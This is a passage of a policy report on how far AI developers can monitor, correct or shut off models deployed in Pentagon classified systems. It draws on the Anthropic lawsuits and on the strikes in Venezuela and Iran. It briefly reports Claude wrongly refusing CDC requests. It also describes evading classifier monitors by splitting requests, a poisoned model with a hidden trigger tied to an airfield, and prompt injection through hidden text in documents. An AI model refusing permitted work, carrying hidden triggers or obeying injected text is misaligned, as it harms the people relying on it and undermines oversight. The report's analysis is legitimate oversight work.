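The classified network is technically separate, so no connection carries the data out. A developer can get around this by putting its own software and people inside the network, as OpenAI says it is doing. Secrecy law still restricts whom those people may tell about what they see. If officials declassified the record, that restriction would end, but someone would still have to send the company a copy.

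Contract terms can keep a developer from seeing information about military use even when that information is neither secret nor on an isolated network. For example, GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, so a supplier could probably receive a weekly total of blocked requests without anyone breaking secrecy law. If it doesn't, that is probably because the contract doesn't provide for it. A developer that sells through an integrator may not have a Pentagon contract under which to ask.

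Nobody has published enough to show which of these reasons keeps the Claude Gov risk scores from Anthropic, and all of them could apply. Which reasons apply matters for any future agreement, because a company can negotiate for a summary of the scores but not for an exemption from the law on classified information.

A company may know about military uses of its models that it doesn't disclose publicly. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a letter asking AI companies which models they had supplied to the Pentagon, in which computing environments and at what classification levels. The office invited them to send the details by classified courier if necessary. A company could lawfully give a senator this information and still decline to give it to a reporter.

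### What each company says it sees

Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The California order finds, more specifically, that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts and lacks "direct visibility" into how the department uses Claude. Anthropic's role in deployment is limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor.

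These findings are fairly strong evidence, because the government had every reason to rebut them. Its case originally relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, but the government later retreated from that claim. In the separate Washington case, it also abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court upheld that designation on other grounds in September. Those concessions are about control, but a connection that let Anthropic alter the model remotely might also have let it collect prompts.

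Still, the findings come from Anthropic's own sworn statements. The court called them undisputed because the government offered no contrary evidence, not because an independent expert had inspected the systems. Anthropic also benefited from stressing how little it could see, because it is hard to portray a company as a saboteur if it can't reach its model.

The word "direct" also matters, because Anthropic does learn some things secondhand. In 2025, it heard that Claude was refusing some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The Pentagon can also send feedback after testing a new model, and Anthropic says its government customers have only ever praised Claude's performance. Through these channels, Anthropic learns what customers choose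 to report, and a unit deliberately breaking the terms would have no reason to report it.

Anthropic would have learned more under an arrangement raised in negotiations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, stated in the lawsuit that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an offer to permit exceptions, while Michael treated it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. A private company would also have learned about a military operation before or during it, which the Pentagon could not be expected to accept.

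OpenAI claims nearly the opposite about its classified deployments. It says its setup "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly through the classifiers it runs. It adds that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI also says this makes its limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract.

OpenAI had reason to stress how much it would see, because it was defending a hurried deal from critics who doubted that its red lines meant anything. Its February statement described future monitoring, and it has not published any results since. In May, the Associated Press reported in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, that OpenAI said its inclusion in that month's classified-network announcement was based on the same agreement, so the promises should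 still apply.

OpenAI's classifiers may now have to work in a harder setting, because its models are apparently running inside an integrator's product, as Claude did. In September, Michael told reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's military system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI has not publicly explained how its classifiers connect to Maven or who receives their alerts.

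Google and xAI have said much less, and neither answered The Intercept's questions about its Pentagon contracts. Unusually for a developer on GenAI.mil, Google hosts its model, Gemini, in its own cloud, so the logs may be on its equipment. That doesn't give the people who develop Gemini permission to read them.

### What a cleared employee can learn and pass on

OpenAI's claim depends partly on its cleared staff. To see classified information in the United States, a person generally needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement with the government, and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. It can be a crime for a cleared employee to give it to anyone who doesn't meet these conditions, including their boss.

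Suppose OpenAI posts an engineer to a combatant command, as its February contract amendment allows, to find out why the model is responding slowly. In the logs, she notices several requests that seem to track Americans at a protest. She can report this to the officer in charge, to the Pentagon's inspector general, or to a cleared colleague assigned to the same work. She can't describe it to OpenAI's chief executive unless he is cleared for that information and officials agree that he needs it. She can't tell the board or the public unless the government authorizes it.

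OpenAI's right to terminate would then be hard to use, because the people who decide whether to end the contract might hear only that a colleague has a serious concern she can't describe. A company can prepare for this by getting security clearances for a few executives and lawyers and having the Pentagon agree in advance that they need to know about suspected breaches. OpenAI may have arranged this in the redacted "System Oversight" section of its amendment.

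A security clearance alone doesn't let a developer see how the military uses its model. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects, but Anthropic still can't see the Pentagon's prompts. A cleared employee working on translation for one agency has no right to read another agency's targeting files.

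The engineer in the example also found the requests by accident. Her job was to make the model work, and she might have fixed the delay without reading any prompts. "In the loop" usually describes a person who takes part in a decision, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether its researchers read logs, review samples or answer questions when the military asks. Only reading logs or reviewing samples would help much with checking compliance with its red lines.

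### Why a classifier can't see the operation

OpenAI's other tool is the classifier, which can check far more requests than any employee could. But it relies mostly on content, while OpenAI's red lines mostly concern how people use the answers.

Suppose an officer asks a model when a building has the fewest people in it. He may want to bomb it at night to spare civilians, deliver medicine without drawing a crowd, or arrest someone who lives there. The text could be identical in all three cases. If the answer goes to an autonomous weapon, compliance with OpenAI's contract may depend on whether a person reviews the target before the weapon fires. That review happens in other software or in person, after the classifier has run.

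A large system can make the problem worse by breaking one operation into many small requests. For example, it might have the model translate a message, pull out place names, and compare two reports in separate requests, none of which looks like targeting. A classifier might recognize the pattern, as investigators do on a public service, but only if it had access to all the requests and could tell that they belonged together.

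Someone also has to review the alerts. If a network handles 100,000 requests a day and ten of them cross a red line, a very good classifier might catch eight. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it will raise about 500 false alarms. A cleared reviewer would have to find the eight real cases among 508 alerts, and would often need to ask the unit what it was doing. The military could answer, refuse, or say that the reviewer had no need to know.

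The public evidence therefore does not fully support OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines. Its classifiers could detect some violations, especially when the user states the purpose in the request, which is more than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. But a lack of alerts would not show that nobody had crossed a line. To show that, OpenAI would need information about the operations themselves, which it would have to get from the customer it was checking.

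### The raid that captured Maduro

On February 13, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the military got access through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately respond to its questions.

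The reports don't establish what Claude did in the raid. It may have helped choose bombing targets or summarized weather reports. An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre called Claude's role unclear and noted that its abilities ranged from processing PDFs to piloting drones. The article also gave the Venezuelan defense ministry's figure of 83 deaths.

Anthropic seems to have asked its business partner how its model was used. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026), summarizing the Journal, wrote that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude had been used in the raid that captured Maduro. Axios went further, reporting that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026).

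In Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation. The spokesperson added that all uses must follow Anthropic's policies and that the company works closely with partners "to ensure compliance". Anthropic later told the courts that it had no way to check the prompts, so it must have meant that it did this through contracts and conversations.

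The lawsuit produced a partial official account. Michael stated in March that an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor that supports the military, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in an operation. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't name the operation or the vendor, but it records that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. He did so before the government's measures against Anthropic began on February 27. The operation therefore can't have been the strikes on Iran, which began the next day, and was most likely the Maduro raid.

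The court found nothing in the administrative record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Amodei's reassurance suggests that by late February, Anthropic knew at least roughly what the military had done with Claude, but the reported question to Palantir suggests it learned this from others after the raid.

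Michael's memorandum justifying the supply-chain risk designation listed the executive's question among its reasons. A developer with no access to the logs has few ways to learn about a possible breach except by asking the integrator. Because the Pentagon treated one such question as evidence of hostility, other suppliers may be reluctant to ask.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that Trump launched the attack with the help of Anthropic's tools. Unnamed people told the newspaper that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, simulated battles and "target identification". The command declined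 to comment on specific systems.

That report describes how the command used Claude in general and doesn't connect it to any particular target. "Target identification" could mean anything from finding a building in satellite reports to recommending a strike on it. In June, Manson and Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that the command used Maven, which included Claude and other AI tools, to help generate "points of interest", support decisions and speed up operations.

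The clearest official confirmation came almost in passing in September, when Michael said the Pentagon had moved all its Maven and Palantir work to other models "months ago". That confirmed on the record that some of this work had used Claude, but he did not describe what Claude had done in the war.

No public account gives the date Anthropic learned of Claude's role in the Iran campaign. The company knew long before the war that Palantir had built Claude into classified systems, and two days before the bombing began, Amodei publicly listed operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, so it could have expected Claude to play some part. There is no sign that it knew about individual targets beforehand or had a record of them afterwards.

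### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Manson and Chang reported that an estimated 120 children were killed. Elese, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, reported at least 150 deaths in total but noted that the United Nations had not confirmed a number. She also cited a New York Times report, based on officials' accounts of preliminary findings, that outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken US strike.

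When Bloomberg published the interview with Amodei on June 10, the Pentagon was still investigating the strike and had not publicly accepted responsibility for it. Later that month, Amnesty International USA reported that Trump had called the strike unintentional, said the investigation was continuing, and referred questions to Hegseth.

In June, more than three months after the strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was asked whether Claude had played a role. He told Manson and Chang, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". That went further than the company's response to the Maduro story in February, when it said it could not comment, which left open whether it knew.

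Amodei also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human made the final decision. But if Anthropic couldn't see how the military had used Claude, it couldn't see whether an officer had examined this target either. He may have been relying on the Pentagon's general assurances that people approve strikes. Those assurances may well be true, but they come from the customer, and he stated his conclusion more firmly than his evidence allowed.

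People can also approve targets with little review. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of military AI, warned in the same article that faster targeting could turn human approval into a "rubber stamp". Central Command said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared the list weeks earlier. The model's logs would probably contain Claude's answers but not how long officers spent checking them.

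None of this shows that Claude contributed to the strike. Maven contained other AI tools, and staff could have put an outdated entry on a target list without using a language model. Claude might also have repeated the outdated information, or flagged a problem that people missed. The logs could help distinguish between these possibilities by showing whether anyone asked Claude about the site, what data the request contained and how Claude answered. If the logs still exist, the Pentagon's investigators can obtain them from the department's systems or its contractors, but Anthropic has no copy.

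## What can the developer change or stop after deployment?

If Anthropic had learned during the Iran campaign that a unit was using Claude in a way its contract prohibited, it would have needed a way to stop that use. A developer has several ways to do this on its public service but may have almost none on a classified network.

### Five separate powers

After delivering a model, a developer may still be able to change the model or the classifiers around it, block a user, shut the service down, or withhold the next version. A company can have one of these powers without the others. Hegseth could have meant several of them when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

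The table shows who holds each power in four settings. The two middle columns rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own descriptions. The edge column is an inference from the fact that the military would normally own the machine.

| Power | Developer's public service | OpenAI's classified cloud, by OpenAI's account | Claude's classified deployment, by Anthropic's account | Edge device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
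| Change the model | Developer | Not stated | Anthropic can only offer a replacement; the Pentagon decides whether to install it | Military user, with a new copy from the developer |
| Change the classifiers | Developer | OpenAI | Not Anthropic; Claude Gov's monitor can't block anything | Military user, if the device has any |
| Block a user | Developer | Not stated | The Pentagon or its contractors | Military user |
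| Shut the service down | Developer | OpenAI may terminate the contract after a breach; technical switch not stated | The Pentagon or its contractors | Military user |
| Withhold the next version | Developer | Not stated | Anthropic | Developer |

The clearest power OpenAI claims is control of the classifiers. If every request has to pass through software that OpenAI runs, the company may also be able to stop the service by switching that software off. This would work only if the classifiers "fail closed", meaning that nothing gets through when they stop working. If they "fail open", requests reach the model unchecked. A commander who relies on the system in combat might prefer classifiers that fail open, while a company worried about misuse would want them to fail closed. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover which design it uses.

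If OpenAI exercised its right to terminate the contract, the model would keep running until somebody turned it off. The Pentagon could deny that it had breached the contract and keep using the model during the legal dispute.

Anthropic says it kept only one of the five powers, the ability to withhold the next version. That power matters more when models improve quickly. In April 2026, about a month after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. A customer that wants the new model has a reason to stay on tolerable terms with its supplier, although Hegseth had also threatened to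 compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act.

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain uses before delivering it, and those refusals would still work on a drone with no radio link. But if the military later finds a use that nobody foresaw, the developer can't add a refusal to a copy it can't reach.

### How an urgent correction reaches a classified copy

Suppose Anthropic discovers that the current Claude sometimes swaps the day and month when it translates dates in foreign documents. An analyst might then think a May 6 sighting happened on June 5. On the public service, Anthropic could add a system instruction within hours, return users to an older model, and later release a corrected one.

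On a classified network, the correction has to go through other organizations. The California court described much of this process, relying on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. This report adds two ordinary engineering steps to his account, the workaround and the installation described below.

1. Anthropic warns the Pentagon or its main contractor. It can't search the prompts to find out which translations went wrong.
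2. Users and integrators work around the fault. An integrator could add an instruction to spell out the month, or tell analysts to check dates by hand.
3. Anthropic trains a replacement. Claude models can't take a small patch like ordinary software, so a new model has to replace the old one completely.
4. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the replacement. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.
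5. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the new model and when to deploy it.
6. Technicians install it on each network, and the integrator checks that its own software still works.

Every organization on this route can delay the correction. Anthropic may need weeks to train the replacement, the cloud provider may find a security problem, and the Pentagon's testers may have other models to test first. A commander may also reasonably refuse a new model during an operation, because staff have learned how the old one fails and the replacement might get dates right but translate place names worse. In an emergency, the main protection is therefore likely to be the workaround, which Anthropic doesn't control.

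OpenAI's arrangement might let it respond to some faults faster, because it could add a classifier that flags translated dates while its researchers work on the model. But that update would put new software on a classified network, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has to test it first. If it does, the Pentagon can delay a change to what OpenAI calls its own safety stack. If it doesn't, OpenAI can change how a military system behaves during an operation, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

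### Could Anthropic disable or alter Claude?

Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of hidden back doors and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

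Ramasamy swore that Anthropic had no technical means of doing this. By his account, a deployed Claude model is static, so it can't degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. That leaves no room for a back door, a remote kill switch or a way for Anthropic's staff to log in. It also answers the worry about drift, at least as Michael described it, because new data from Anthropic can't reach a model whose weights don't change. (A static model does go out of date, since it knows nothing of events after its training unless someone supplies the information.)

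Ramasamy's employer had an interest in his answer, but the government's conduct supports it. Michael had mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for software intrusions, but the government never claimed to have found any. Its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their arguments. On March 24, a week after he predicted a shutdown, Michael filed another declaration that discussed only the risk from model updates. The lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

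Ramasamy's account covers only what Anthropic itself could do. Anthropic's partners AWS and Palantir ran the platforms that hosted Claude, so their staff could presumably have switched it off. Anthropic might in theory have asked them to, but nothing in the court's account suggests that it did, and both companies had their own business with the Pentagon to protect.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, which is a more serious technical concern than a remote switch. For example, a model could behave normally until a prompt mentioned a particular airfield, and then give slightly wrong distances. Testers who never mentioned that airfield would miss the fault. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, replied that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it will perform, had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate,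 and decides when to install any new model. Those are good reasons to reject an emergency measure, but testing might still miss a carefully hidden trigger.

The argument's main weakness is that it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so OpenAI, Google or xAI could poison an update too. That left the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, which Michael based on the company's contract demands, its conduct in the press, and one executive's question about an operation. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

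### Two designations and two lawsuits

Hegseth made the designation on March 3 under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under FASCSA can go only to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on March 9.

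In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers. The Washington judges, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war.

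The government treated the April order as a ruling about control. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that the military needs "full access" to models built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Axios reported that the split between the courts kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts but let it continue working with other agencies.

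The D.C. Circuit heard argument on May 19, but Lin ruled first, deciding nearly every claim in Anthropic's favor on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, so openly insisting on contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. After the D.C. Circuit ruled the following month, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case.

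On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. The government had abandoned its claim about deployed models, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* similarly reports that the majority concluded Claude's training could itself constrain military operations.

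This argument is better than the one about a kill switch, because a refusal that Anthropic trained into Claude could stop an officer's work at a bad moment, and he could not remove it. The evidence for that danger was thin, though. The law firm Steptoe reports in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. The refusals were almost certainly the ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Anthropic had helped fix. If the operation was the one Michael described in California, Amodei had already disavowed any objection to it.

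The majority also held that FASCSA doesn't require bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

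### Less control, weaker enforcement

Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means. That was Anthropic's best defense in California. A company with no access to its model can't shut it off during a battle, but it also can't stop a unit from using the model to track protesters. If it finds out, it can complain, sue or end the contract.

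OpenAI says it can update the classifiers on a running system, so it claims more of the power Michael feared than Anthropic had. If a filter that OpenAI added overnight blocked an officer's request for help ranking targets, it would look to him much like sabotage, because a system that worked the day before would no longer do the job. Yet the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day it moved to cut off Anthropic.

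The Pentagon could defend this difference on the grounds that a supplier's intentions matter as well as its abilities, since OpenAI had accepted the all-lawful-purposes standard and Anthropic had not. The unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may also limit its updates. The "System Oversight" section, which The Intercept received fully redacted, might specify how much notice OpenAI must give before changing a classifier, or whether it can suspend the service. The heading could also refer to the Pentagon's oversight of OpenAI.

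The D.C. Circuit's decision makes such control risky for a supplier. According to CCIA, the majority defined "manipulate" neutrally, as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Read literally, those definitions cover an OpenAI-operated classifier that blocks a military request. Henderson similarly objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain risk once it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling would also cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills.

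Hegseth would still have to decide that excluding OpenAI was necessary, which is unlikely while he and the company get along. Exclusion would become a risk if OpenAI used the control it advertises to block something the Pentagon wanted to do. President Trump's June memorandum against suppliers that prevent the use of military AI also suggests this risk.

Anthropic's lack of control after deployment didn't protect it in Washington, because the judges could rely on its role in training the model. A cautious supplier might conclude from the two cases that it should accept the customer's terms, keep few technical powers and train few refusals. Nobody would then be able to enforce any usage terms that remained.

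A contract could allow an orderly exit but not a sudden shutoff. For example, a supplier could give up any remote off switch but keep the right to leave after six months' notice, and the Pentagon could test each classifier update before it took effect. Troops would then not lose a system in the middle of an operation. Anthropic offered something close to this when Amodei repeatedly told the Pentagon that the company would help it move to another supplier. The drawback is that a violation could continue to harm people for six months after the supplier gave notice.

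### Does cloud-only hosting keep OpenAI's models out of autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its contract excludes by allowing only cloud deployment. Of the protections OpenAI cites, the cloud-only limit is the only one that would make such a use technically impossible.

In a hypothetical two-part weapon system, a language model in a classified cloud analyzes intercepted messages and surveillance reports to determine which parked truck is a missile launcher, then sends the truck's coordinates to a launch computer. The computer loads them into a missile, which has no language model on board and flies to that point using its own simple guidance. If nobody has to approve the target, the combined system meets the Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it selects and attacks targets without further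 human action.

To give a missile its target, the model only has to connect to the launch computer once, before launch, so jamming the missile's radio in flight would not prevent it. Speed is not much of an obstacle either, since a target such as a parked truck will probably still be there ten seconds later. OpenAI's argument therefore fails for weapons that receive their targets before launch, as well as for those that stay connected.

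The argument does hold for a drone that loses its link, where cloud-only hosting is a real restriction, and it may hold for weapons that have to react quickly. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may have only seconds to fire, which could be too little time for a large model to receive the data and return an answer.

Cloud hosting also lets OpenAI run and update its classifiers. They can check a request for coordinates before the model answers, which makes it possible to block the request, though they often can't tell how an answer will be used. If a copy of the model is on a drone, the classifiers may not be running there, and OpenAI can't easily update them if they are.

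OpenAI could control which other programs can connect to the model. If staff could reach it only through a chat window, a person would have to copy each set of coordinates into the launch computer. That person might do it without thinking, but would at least be able to stop. OpenAI mentions no such restriction in its statement, and Maven, where its models apparently already run, does much more than provide a chat window.

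"Cloud" also needs a definition. Suppose a cloud company put a container of servers on a base near the front, and the servers could keep working without an outside connection. OpenAI could call this a cloud deployment because a provider runs it, while the soldiers there might well call it an edge deployment. The contract clauses OpenAI has published use neither "cloud" nor "edge", so they don't settle which description would apply.

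### Replacing Claude

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost as soon as President Trump ordered them to on February 27. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Much of this work probably meant shutting off access to an online service.

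The military needed far longer. Trump and Hegseth gave it up to six months, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by September 1. On September 10, Michael told reporters that the move was about 90% complete on classified systems and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Maven had already switched. Mondaq gives the Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities as September 30, so the department seems to have allowed itself about an extra month. Lin's injunction may have relaxed the original deadline.

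Michael did not say what the 90% measured. It could be the share of systems, users or requests, and the remaining 10% could include the systems hardest to change.

To replace a model inside a larger system, staff have to find every use of it, including those inside contractors' products. They also need a replacement that the Pentagon has approved for the same network, which was a problem at first because Claude had been the only model on the most sensitive systems. Engineers have to revise and retest the instructions they wrote for Claude, since these may work badly with ChatGPT or Grok. Analysts who knew Claude's typical mistakes then have to learn another model's.

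Deciding what counts as using Claude is also difficult. A logistics program that Claude helped write contains no copy of Claude and will run without it. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis", partly because it was unclear which rules applied to products containing Anthropic-assisted work. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products, or certify that they don't use them, unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

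Trump threatened Anthropic, which the government had called a security risk, with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out. If Ramasamy's description is accurate, the copies of Claude already on classified networks would have kept running after Anthropic stopped helping. The Pentagon would have lost technical support, corrections and new versions, which matter less over six months than over several years.

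Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whoever made it. With several suppliers approved for the same networks, the Pentagon should be able to replace one faster next time. That also weakens the one power Anthropic had kept, the ability to withhold the next version, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor's model instead.

The Pentagon reportedly said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, which suggests that the replacement finished roughly on Michael's revised schedule. That statement is known only secondhand, and it leaves unclear whether the National Security Agency has also stopped using Mythos. A win for Anthropic on rehearing would not by itself bring Claude back, because the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers.

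## Who tests these editions and oversees their use?

When a developer can neither monitor nor stop a deployed model, other people have to catch its faults and misuse. Testers can look for problems before anyone installs the model. After that, commanders, inspectors, legislators, judges and journalists must do so.

### What testing is on record?

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model, what they found and which risks remain. Anthropic didn't mention a system card when it announced Claude Gov, but said the testing was the same as for its other models. The Department of War release on Grok for Government cites a data-security accreditation but mentions no safety tests. Either edition may have a classified card, but neither announcement includes results that the public could compare with those of the ordinary model.

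Test results for the public model are a poor substitute for results from the government edition, because they depend on safeguards that the government edition may lack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers send a public model 1,000 requests that no edition should answer. The model refuses 900 and a classifier blocks 90 of the rest, so ten harmful answers get through. A government edition of the same model refuses only 600, and its classifier, like Claude Gov's monitor, can flag requests but not block them, so 400 harmful answers get through. It could be true that both editions had "the same" testing, even though one failed 1% of the time and the other 40%.

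Test results also depend on the tools the model uses. If a public chatbot misreads a report, it writes a wrong sentence, which the user may notice. Inside Maven, the same model could turn that misreading into a point on a map that other staff rely on. A captured document could also contain hidden text instructing the model to ignore certain vehicles. This attack matters much more when the model reads thousands of such documents than when it answers one person's questions. Testers would have to try the whole system to find these faults.

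The Pentagon does some testing of its own. According to Axios, Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that the department can test the company's models before deployment. The California court described tests that imitate real work, which show whether a model does its job but not necessarily how it handles requests it should decline.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department "lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks", particularly for open-ended uses. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring them. Without one, an Army office and a Navy office could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and have no way to tell which was right.

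### The government's AI testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026 the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre release access to AI models*.

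CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), says developers often provide CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards" so that evaluators can measure what the models can do. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. A model without its refusals may resemble a permissive government edition more closely than the public product does, so some of this work probably applies to those editions too.

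CAISI's evaluators mostly measure what malicious users could do with a model. These evaluations don't show whether the safeguards remaining on ChatGPT Mil work, or whether a model gives a targeting officer reliable answers. No known CAISI evaluation covers a government edition.

Its independence is also in doubt. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). An evaluator that answers to the White House may find it harder to publish bad news about a model that the president's defense secretary is promoting.

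Foreign testers could partly make up for this, but the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

### The unpublished framework

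In early May, the administration was considering a plan that would have covered government editions directly. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that it would require the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. The plan's weakness is that the Pentagon, the largest buyer, would also test the models.

The order President Trump signed in June instead called for major developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before public release, and gave officials 60 days to finish a framework for doing so, according to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard. The deadline passed on August 1 without an announcement. Three days later, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle the details. The review would apply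 only to closed models, which developers don't let outsiders download.

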